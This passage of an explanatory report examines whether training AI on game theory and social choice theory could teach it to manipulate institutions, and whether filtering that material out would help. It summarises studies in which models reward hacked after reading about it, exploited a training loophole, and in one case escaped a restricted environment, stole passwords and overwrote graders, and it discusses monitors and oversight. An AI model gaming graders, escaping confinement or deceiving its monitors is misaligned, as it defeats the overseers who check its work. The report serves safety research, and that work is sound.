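None of Huan and colleagues' tests involved an opponent. In *Reasoning Like an Economist*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing whether a model can learn strategy from a textbook. They collected 2,100 problems on topics that included game theory, repeated games, mechanism design and common biases in human decisions. They set aside 300 for testing and used the rest to train a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The model first imitated 868 correct solutions from a stronger model and then practised by reinforcement learning, and neither stage involved playing a game.

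The model's accuracy on the 300 test problems rose from 48% to just over 60%. The researchers then had it play ten unfamiliar games against itself, 20 times each. The share of these games that ended in equilibrium rose from 59% before the training to 69% afterwards.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model had acquired a general tendency towards equilibrium play, but the evidence is weak. Two of the ten games account for about three-quarters of the improvement, and results got slightly worse in a game about competition between two firms, where economics training might be expected to help. The model also played ten other games against GPT-4o mini, ten times each before and after training, and its win rate rose from 49% to 56%. With so few games, a change of that size could easily be luck. In a sealed-bid auction, its wins rose from four out of ten to five.

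The model had also been trained on general text before the study began, and the correct answers to the training problems were often the self-interested choice. So the study can't distinguish learning what a rational player would do from learning to answer as one.

### Reading about cheating

The experiments so far were about ability. In 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, Claude's developer, tested whether reading about a kind of misconduct makes a model more likely to engage in it. They presented the study, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, as preliminary. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as altering a test so that faulty code passes.

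The researchers had a model write two large sets of documents. One set described Claude as always reward hacking when it gets the chance, and the other described it as never doing so. The documents discussed reward hacking in general terms but contained no examples of a model doing it. They trained several models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks with some temptation to cheat, such as writing a persuasive phone review from a list of specifications. A separate model judged whether each response was a reward hack. The table shows how often it judged that the two most capable models had reward hacked.

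| Model | No added documents | "Claude never cheats" | "Claude always cheats" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model in an internal series | 4.7% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| Claude Haiku | 4.1% | 2.9% | 7.2% |

The documents that described cheating therefore almost doubled its frequency, but most responses were still honest. The effect was less consistent in other models, and one of them didn't cheat more after reading these documents. Some of the criteria were also vague. A model could count as a reward hacker for using pretentious language, which it might have done for reasons unrelated to its score.

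The models' private notes changed more clearly. In the largest model, the share of notes containing reasoning about how to get a high reward rose from 0.5% to 7.3%. Even the documents about an honest Claude raised it to 2.2%, probably because some of them argued for honesty by explaining that following the user's wishes is the best way to earn a reward.

The most blatant cheating stayed very rare. When a programming task included grading code that could be overwritten, Haiku tried to overwrite it in 0.02% of cases normally and in 0.09% after reading that Claude always cheats.

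Hu and colleagues then trained the Haiku models further, with methods similar to those developers use to turn a raw language model into an assistant. This reduced attempts to overwrite the grading code to zero or nearly zero. It also removed the increase in deception, except under one version of the training, where deceptive reasoning remained at 1.5% instead of 0.1%. Small increases in ordinary reward hacking remained, though some may be due to chance.

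The experiment used far more text on one subject than a normal training run would contain in one place. The set about a cheating Claude had about 150 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and the models were trained on it three times. Later work that uses the same technique also needs a lot of text. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes giving a model a single habit by turning 11 invented facts into 33,000 ideas for documents and writing one to ten documents for each idea.

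Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, studied the same effect in models they trained from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens, mostly from the web. For some models, about 1% of the text was invented documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The systems behaved badly in one version of these documents and well in the other. The researchers then described similar situations and asked each model to choose between a good action and a bad one.

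A model with no added documents chose the bad action 45% of the time. Adding documents about bad behaviour raised this to 51%, and adding documents about good behaviour lowered it to 9%.

The rise to 51% is less alarming than it looks. Choosing at random would give 50%, so neither model had much of a preference. The researchers had also written nearly 2,800 documents about bad behaviour for each question, based on the situation in that question. On a second set of questions, for which they wrote no documents, the model chose the bad action 40% of the time with or without the bad-behaviour documents. The documents about good behaviour lowered that figure to 6%.

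Further training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about good AI behaviour chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model with no added documents. Even the model trained on documents about bad behaviour now did better than the one with no added documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. They also found that documents about bad behaviour could have a lasting effect if they came near the end of initial training.

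### Rewarding a cheat that the model has read about

Reading about a behaviour may matter more when later training rewards it. Berglund and colleagues tested this by asking LLaMA-7B, a small model from Meta, to write film reviews as Pangolin. During training, the model earned up to 1 point for a positive review and 10 points for answering in German, a loophole that the prompt didn't mention.

After 500 training steps, the model that had read the descriptions of Pangolin answered in German 88% of the time and earned 9.16 points on average. The other model, which hadn't read them, learned to write very positive reviews but never discovered the loophole, and stayed at 0.94 points.

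Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that a model produces. Nothing led the second model to answer an English prompt in German, so it never received the larger reward. The first model only had to answer in German occasionally for the reward to strengthen the behavior. By the end of training, it tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot.

The same could happen with a theorem about manipulation. In a Borda election with four candidates, a model in training would soon find a false ballot that gets it a better result by accident, because there are only 24 rankings to try. It would be much less likely to stumble on entering an auction under two names, or on using its bids to signal a threat to a rival. A model that had read the proofs about false names would have a reason to try bidding under two names.

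In a related result, Hu and colleagues found that reading documents can leave a model with a tendency that appears only when later training rewards cheating. They first trained models that had read their documents to be helpful, and afterwards all of the models rarely reasoned about reward. They then trained the models on tasks that rewarded both honest solutions and cheats. All the models cheated more, but those that had read that Claude always cheats also reasoned about reward much more often than the others.

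Practice at cheating can also lead to other kinds of misconduct. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Anthropic's large Opus class on 80 sets of tasks that they knew contained loopholes. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the trained model broke out of its restricted environment, stole passwords and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key. The version from before this training never made such attacks. The trained model was also willing to tamper with its own reward and to give advice on building biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader.

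But the model appeared well behaved in tests with no obvious grader and no reward for misbehaving, and the researchers found no sign that it wanted to protect itself or sabotage their work. This is somewhat reassuring for ordinary conversation, but much less so for institutions. A rating scheme, a judged debate or an audit that reports a score gives the model a grader to satisfy, so a model like this would be most likely to cheat under the oversight mechanisms discussed earlier.

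Training a model to reason can weaken its restraint even when the training tasks are harmless. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that models trained this way became more willing to comply with requests in general, and sometimes disregarded their safety rules after reasoning that a harmful request wasn't so harmful. Adding a small amount of training on safety reasoning largely solved the problem. That addition would introduce material about people and harm, so a developer who planned to train a model only on mathematics would have to decide whether to include it.

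### What a theorem corpus might teach

Hu and colleagues' documents contained claims about Claude, the model that was reading them, whereas a proof in social choice theory, such as the proof that the Borda count is manipulable, contains no claims about its reader. It also contains no recommendation to cast a false ballot, and its author may well have written it to help people design a better rule.

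There is still reason to worry, because whether a text recommends cheating may not matter. The documents about Claude changed behaviour even though they neither recommended cheating nor contained examples of it. Some of them made general claims that resemble a theorem, such as that the best way for an agent to maximise reward is to exploit the reward function in unintended ways. A model may be trained on thousands of proofs, and in nearly all of them an agent with a goal compares the outcomes of its possible reports and submits the one that serves it best, true or not, without considering whether lying is wrong.

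Exercises may influence a model more than proofs do. A model trained on Bonanno's exercise about Voter 3 is rewarded for producing the lie, so it practises the voter's part as well as reading about it. There is some evidence that such practice affects how a model describes itself. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recounts an experiment in which researchers trained models to choose risky options, and the models later described themselves as risky, although nobody had told them so. A model that had solved many exercises by finding the best lie might similarly come to treat that as what it does. This would fit Hubinger's suspicion that a system which models agents is more likely to become one.

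On the other side of the argument, a model has to connect a description to itself before it can imitate it. Hu and colleagues' documents named Claude, Tice and colleagues' were about AI systems, and Berglund and colleagues' prompts told the model which chatbot to be, whereas a theorem is about "voter i". A model has no more reason to identify with voter i than with a triangle in a geometry proof, and a model trained only on mathematics might have no concept of itself at all. Even documents about AI misconduct had no effect on answers to Tice and colleagues' second set of questions, so it would be surprising if theorems about an abstract voter had a large effect.

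Existing models also show that knowing the theory doesn't determine how a model behaves. Most large models were presumably trained on a good deal of game theory, since it is standard textbook material. Yet the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models are surprisingly cooperative in games that reward self-interest, although this is less clear for newer reasoning models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The models played competitive games in similar ways but differed in how much they cooperated, and the paper attributes such differences to how each developer trains its models. If learning game theory determined a model's behavior, models from different developers should behave more alike.

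This argument is weaker for a STEM AI than for the models in those studies. Their cooperation may come from the large amount of human writing in which people keep promises and share, or from later training on human ratings. A model trained only on mathematics would have had neither, and the self-interested agents in proofs might be the only examples of behaviour in its training data.

Mechanism design would at least give a model some examples of honesty. In a proof about the second-price auction or deferred acceptance, the self-interested agent tells the truth, but only because it would gain nothing by lying. The documents about an honest Claude gave the same reason for following the user's wishes, and training on them made the largest model slightly more likely to think about reward.

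Proofs alone seem unlikely to make a model try to game an institution. The more likely danger is that a model learns about a manipulation and is then rewarded in later training for trying it. The Pangolin experiment shows this sequence on a small scale, with a trick much simpler than anything in auction theory.

No published experiment appears to have trained a model on mathematics alone and then tested whether it games a procedure. The small networks that learned to manipulate elections were trained without human text or theorems, and they were rewarded directly for lies that improved their results. A better test would train three models from scratch on the same mathematics, except that one would get no social choice theory, one would get its theorems and proofs, and one would get the exercises as well. Researchers could then compare how the models behave in elections they haven't seen.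 *Strategy, Not Payoffs* (2026) sets out a similar comparison for games, in which researchers train a model on the equilibrium of one game and measure how much closer it gets to the equilibrium of another.

Such a test would be hard to interpret. A model trained only on mathematics might not understand a request to vote, so the researchers would have to present the election as a formal problem, with a ranking, a rule and a list of ballots. The model would have seen such problems only as exercises with a correct answer. If it replied with the false ballot that led to a result higher in its ranking, it could be either manipulating an election or just solving an exercise.

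## Whether the knowledge can be left out of training

A developer worried about these results could remove game theory and social choice theory from the training data. Whether this would help depends on how much other mathematics the developer would also have to remove, and whether a capable system could derive the missing results itself.

### What a filter would have to cut

Much of the material is in economics journals, computer-science papers on voting and textbooks such as Bonanno's. A keyword search would find most of these because they use words like "strategyproof" and "incentive-compatible", which rarely appear elsewhere.

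Formal proof libraries are easier to overlook. They contain theorems written in a language that a program called a proof assistant can check line by line, which makes them attractive training data for a mathematical AI. Nipkow wrote his proofs of Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem for a proof assistant. *A Reexamination of Proof Approaches for the Impossibility Theorem* (2023) cites an entry on classical results in social choice theory from a public library, the Archive of Formal Proofs. *Voting Theory in the Lean Theorem Prover* (2021) covers the subject in Lean, another widely used proof assistant. According to *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016), Arrow's theorem was the first economic problem to attract people who work on machine-checked proofs, because the subject was new to them but used structures they already knew, such as linear orders.

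A linear order is a ranking without ties, and no filter could remove rankings from mathematics. Reasoning about opponents is almost as widespread. In 1928, John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem for games where one player's gain is the other's loss. If both players can randomise, the highest average payoff that the first can guarantee herself equals the lowest that the second can hold her to. The theorem is closely tied to linear programming duality, which is a basic tool for proving that a solution to an optimisation problem is the best possible. Computer scientists also use the theorem to prove limits on algorithms that make random choices, by treating the algorithm's designer and whoever picks the input as opponents.

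Cryptographers define security through games too. A cipher is secure in one standard sense if an adversary who chooses two messages and sees one of them encrypted can't guess which one it is noticeably more than half the time. Voting terms also appear in complexity theory, where a "dictator" is a function of many yes-or-no inputs that copies one of them, and researchers use "dictatorship tests" to prove that some problems are hard to solve even approximately. *Comparing and Contrasting Arrow's Impossibility Theorem and Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2025) expresses both theorems in a single theory of what can't be computed, so a filter for Arrow's theorem would also catch some mathematical logic.

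A developer could therefore choose a narrow filter, which removes work on voting, auctions and incentives, or a broad one, which removes all reasoning about opponents. The broad filter would remove most of modern cryptography and much of optimisation and complexity theory, which people would presumably want a mathematical AI to know. The narrow filter would leave in the idea most useful to a manipulator, because students of cryptography learn to assume that an adversary will exploit any weakness in a procedure.

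### What filtering has achieved

Researchers have tested filters mainly on biology and medicine. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep language models ignorant of biology that might help someone make a weapon. They had another model list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. The simpler version of their filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, about 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. In the other version, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. They then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch.

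The filtered models did no better than chance on one test of the missing knowledge, and filtering didn't measurably harm their performance on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the missing material to see how fast they would learn it. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of such fine-tuning, but the filtered models resisted it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens.

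Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that anyone with the right text could still reverse this filter for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues thought getting the text would be the harder part, because the dataset and tests they used had cost over $200,000 to make. Text on social choice theory is easy to get, because universities give away lecture notes on it.

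Later studies used harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content from the training data while trying to keep biology. When they removed whole documents, their largest model was as weak on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. When they removed individual tokens instead, it was as weak as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power.

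Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also removed medical documents, but at regular intervals during training they used some of the removed documents to push the model away from predicting medical text. The table shows their results for models with about a billion parameters. The first two columns show how much worse the models did than an unfiltered model on test questions, measured by how low a probability they gave the correct answers. The last column shows how much medical text each model needed to match the unfiltered one at predicting such text.

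| Method | Loss in medicine | Loss in biology | Tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Removing tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Removing documents, then "unlearning" after training | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Removing documents and suppressing medicine during training | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

The catch-up figures are far below O'Brien and colleagues' 300 million, but they aren't comparable because the two studies used different models, subjects and tests. Even with suppression, Glarou and Jaggi's model caught up after reading about a ten-thousandth as much text as it had seen in training. The biology column shows that every method did some damage to the neighbouring subject, so removing game theory could also damage subjects close to it.

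Maiwald and colleagues found a similar pattern in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly affected the rest of their performance. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance, for $47 to $79 with the largest model. Missing information may not even explain all of the resistance in such experiments. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that how fast O'Brien and colleagues' models relearn may also depend on how their parameters are arranged.

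In all these tests, the threat is an outsider who deliberately retrains a published model. A developer who keeps a mathematical AI private has less to fear from outsiders, but the results suggest that the AI would quickly learn the subject if later training included a modest amount of it.

### Supplying the missing text

An AI may not need to learn the material if someone gives it the relevant page. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the abstract was in the prompt, as did the unfiltered model. An extra safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text prevented this, but no defence they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with the supplied text.

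The relevant material in social choice theory can be very short. The greedy algorithm for finding a false ballot has three steps, and the definition of a strategyproof rule is one inequality. An AI trained without them could still look up either with a search tool, and a user who wanted help with an election could paste them in.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds filtering more effective against broad areas of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. This suggests a filter might remove a model's knowledge of Gibbard's proof without making the model any less willing to exploit a voting rule.

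Some relevant text could also get through the filter. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier identifies text about a subject, which isn't always the text that teaches the skill. They note that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from phrases quoted in its English training documents. An aside about voters in a combinatorics paper might be enough for a strong mathematical system to learn from.

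*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data that a filter has approved. The question is hard to answer for biology, where nobody can deduce how a particular virus mutates without observing it, but less so for mathematics, where new results are proved from old ones.

### Proving the theorems again

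Suppose a filter has removed every statement of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, but a system still knows what a strategyproof rule is. It could start with the smallest interesting case, two voters and three alternatives. Each voter can rank the alternatives in six ways, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 profiles. A rule chooses one of three winners at each profile, so there are 3³⁶ possible rules, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁷. Checking them all at a million per second would take nearly 4,800 years.

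A solver avoids checking them one by one. The user describes the rule with 108 yes-or-no statements, such as "a wins at profile 1", one for each profile and alternative. The user then lists the conditions the rule must meet:

- Exactly one alternative wins at each profile.
- Each alternative wins at some profile.
- Each voter's favourite loses at some profile, so neither voter is a dictator.
- No lie is ever profitable.

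The last condition covers 36 × 2 × 5 = 360 ways for one voter to misreport. Three combinations of winners would make each misreport worthwhile, so the solver has to exclude 1,080 combinations, some of them duplicates.

For example, suppose Voter 2 truly ranks the alternatives b, a, c. If a wins when she reports honestly, b can't win when she reports b, c, a instead, because she would gain by lying. This one condition eliminates a ninth of all the rules, about 1.7 × 10¹⁶. The solver tries a winner at one profile, derives what follows at the others, and goes back to try another when it reaches a contradiction. With so few statements, a modern solver should take less than a second to find that no rule meets all the conditions.

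This proves the theorem only for two voters and three alternatives. To extend it, someone has to show that any exception with more voters or alternatives would lead to a smaller exception. One way to remove a voter is to make two voters always cast the same ballot. Since the smallest case has no exceptions, it would then follow that larger cases have none either.

The computer scientists Pingzhong Tang and Fangzhen Lin used this combination of a general argument and a computer search to prove Arrow's theorem and the Muller–Satterthwaite theorem, according to *Automated Reasoning in Social Choice Theory* (2014). The Muller–Satterthwaite theorem is the part of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem that starts from monotonicity, so only the short first step of Reny's proof is missing from a proof of the full theorem. Tang and Lin also found a new theorem about group rankings that satisfy Arrow's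 independence condition.

Christian Geist and Ulle Endriss automated the choice of conditions too. *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory* (2014) studies how to extend someone's preferences over single options to sets of options, a problem that makes it hard to say when a voter gains under a rule with several winners. Geist and Endriss translated the possible conditions into logic for a fixed number of options and had a computer search for combinations that contradict one another. The search produced 84 impossibility theorems, each minimal, meaning that dropping any one condition removes the contradiction. Some were variants of known results, and others were unlike anything in the literature.

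These programs had no mathematical training. By late 2026, the best AI systems could prove new research-level theorems, which is much harder than reconstructing a proof as short as Reny's. The proofs in this section came from solvers and from people using proof assistants, so they aren't direct evidence that a language model has done original work in social choice theory. But there is little reason to think the subject would be especially difficult for one.

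A filter might do more to keep an AI from asking about strategyproof rules than from working out the answers. People had to write the conditions for the solvers, and a system that had never come across the idea of a strategyproof rule might not think to look for one. But an AI with a stake in an election doesn't need that idea to vote strategically. It only has to work out which ballot would get it the best result, and the small networks that Holliday and colleagues trained learned to do that without any theory.

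### Two views on leaving out people

In 2021, Garrabrant debated Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, on whether AI systems should avoid modelling humans. Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding it had changed since his post with Kumar, and he now cared most about whether people could tell what a system was thinking about. He thought that with twenty years' work, researchers might learn to distinguish a system that thinks about physics from one that thinks about people. He had no hope that they could distinguish a system that models people to help them from one that does so to manipulate them. He therefore thought it safer to forbid systems to think about people at all.

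Rohin Shah was more optimistic about oversight. He argued that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task, and less on whether people supervise its training. In his example, feedback on how a system reasons might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten (a number he said he had made up) but add only 1% in a marketing system. He thought that learning to reason from scratch would be much harder than learning from people, and guessed that plans based on human oversight were over a hundred times more likely to work.

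They agreed that the risks differ in kind. A system that learns without human guidance might reason in ways that nobody understands, while a system under close human guidance learns a lot about its overseers. Garrabrant didn't claim to know which was worse, but he wanted more research on systems without human models because so few people were working on them. Rohin Shah accepted that such a system might be safer if it were only somewhat more intelligent than people. He feared that a far more intelligent one might seek more resources, learn about humans quickly and then turn on them.

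Social choice theory complicates Garrabrant's plan because a monitor that looks for thoughts about people would have to either allow or flag reasoning about the abstract "voter i" of a proof. If the monitor allows it, a system could plan around its overseers in the same abstract terms. If the monitor flags it, a system that knows game theory will set off constant false alarms. This may be the best argument for filtering the subject out of training. Even if the system could work out the theorems again, the monitor could flag any reasoning about voters or bidders, because no ordinary task would call for it. But it would still have to handle reasoning about the abstract adversaries in cryptography.

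### Leaving out goals instead

Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues have proposed a different kind of restriction, a "Scientist AI" that would know about people and everything else but wouldn't act. It would form hypotheses about the world and use them to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. They argue that it would have no lasting goals and could therefore be a safe basis for very intelligent systems. The plan would remove the AI's willingness to game an institution, but not its knowledge of how to do so.

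A Scientist AI would know the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, and someone could still use the AI to manipulate an election. In the opening Borda example, Voter 1 could ask for the probability that A wins under each of her 24 possible ballots, then cast the ballot that gives A the best chance. The AI would have answered factual questions honestly, but its answers would have shown her how to gain by misreporting her preferences. A simple program could ask the questions and cast the ballot for her, and the program and the AI together would behave much like an agent.

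Critics have made the same point about chess, where a system that only rates moves becomes a player as soon as someone carries out the highest-rated move. They also think a system that can form hypotheses about the whole world would probably form some about itself.

The reply is that it matters how training selects answers. Training that rewards a system for winning elections favours whatever answers lead to wins, including misleading ones, whereas a system rewarded only for accuracy has no reason to slant its answers to influence what people do with them. This seems right, and it would matter to an overseer, who could ask a Scientist AI where her own audit is weakest and have some reason to trust the answer. But it offers no protection against a person who wants to cheat.

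### The theorems as a defence

The main objection to leaving the theorems out of training is that people need them to build sound oversight. Peer prediction, scoring rules that reward honest probabilities, and strategyproof ways to combine ratings all come from this literature. In Boston, the theory helped repair the school match far more than it helped parents game it.

Even if the theorems were left out of an AI's training data, human designers could still use them to build institutions for it. The objection matters only if people want the AI's help with the design, as they might when they need to check thousands of incentive constraints or prove that a new debate protocol works. A developer could then train one system with the theorems and one without, and let only the first work on oversight. But the first system would also need supervision, and it would understand the rules used to supervise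 it very well.

Filtering the theory out of training would probably hinder defenders more than attackers, because an attacker needs only one profitable lie, and a search can often find one without any theorem. A defender has to show that no profitable lie exists, which a search can't do if there are infinitely many possible bids or reports.

Leaving this knowledge out of training could also make an AI's behaviour harder to interpret. Older models often underbid in second-price auctions even though it gains them nothing, and an overseer who saw a filtered model do the same might mistake it for attempted manipulation.

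Filtering could also make it harder to teach a model which questions to refuse. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the version trained without medical tokens refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one, and it still answered ordinary questions. But the filtered models struggled to distinguish one branch of medicine from another, such as neurology from infectious disease. A model trained without mechanism design might similarly learn to refuse every question about auctions, but be unable to tell a seller who wants to prevent a bidding ring from a bidder who wants to start one.

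### Withholding facts or access

Facts about a particular case are harder to recover than theorems because they don't follow from definitions. An AI could know every theorem in this reference and still be unable to work out which of its tasks an overseer will pick at random to inspect.

Hiding some information about how others vote can also make manipulation harder. Holliday and colleagues' networks could exploit far fewer voting methods when they received only the first-place counts, and people in the Bonn experiment lied successfully much less often when they couldn't see the other ballots.

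A corpus of pure mathematics already leaves out nearly all such facts. The AI would learn them later, from its instructions, its tools and the feedback on its work. For models trained on general text, Rathi and Radford suggest filtering out material about how developers test and monitor AI systems, such as descriptions of honeypots (fake opportunities to misbehave). This would remove far less mathematics than filtering out game theory.

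Facts about reviewers are the hardest to withhold. If people rate an AI's answers during training, the AI can learn what the reviewers like from the ratings. A developer could use different reviewers for training and for later audits, but both groups would probably share many tastes and blind spots. The audit would be more independent if it used a test that doesn't depend on anyone's impression, such as running code or checking a proof.

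Secrecy also has drawbacks. Parents can't rank schools sensibly if they don't know how the match works, and bidders can't catch a dishonest auctioneer if the bids are secret. It is usually better to publish the rule and hide only what participants don't need, such as the random draw for an inspection or other people's ballots before voting closes.

Limits on access work even when the AI knows every way to game an institution. An AI that isn't allowed to vote can't misreport its preferences on a ballot. The FCC could keep telephone companies from signaling to each other through the last digits of their bids by not letting them choose those digits, even though the companies still knew how to signal.

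But an AI with no influence is of little use. A committee that asks an AI for a shortlist gives it some control over the result, even if the AI knows little game theory. The members could limit that control by adding options before they vote, but they might add spoilers.
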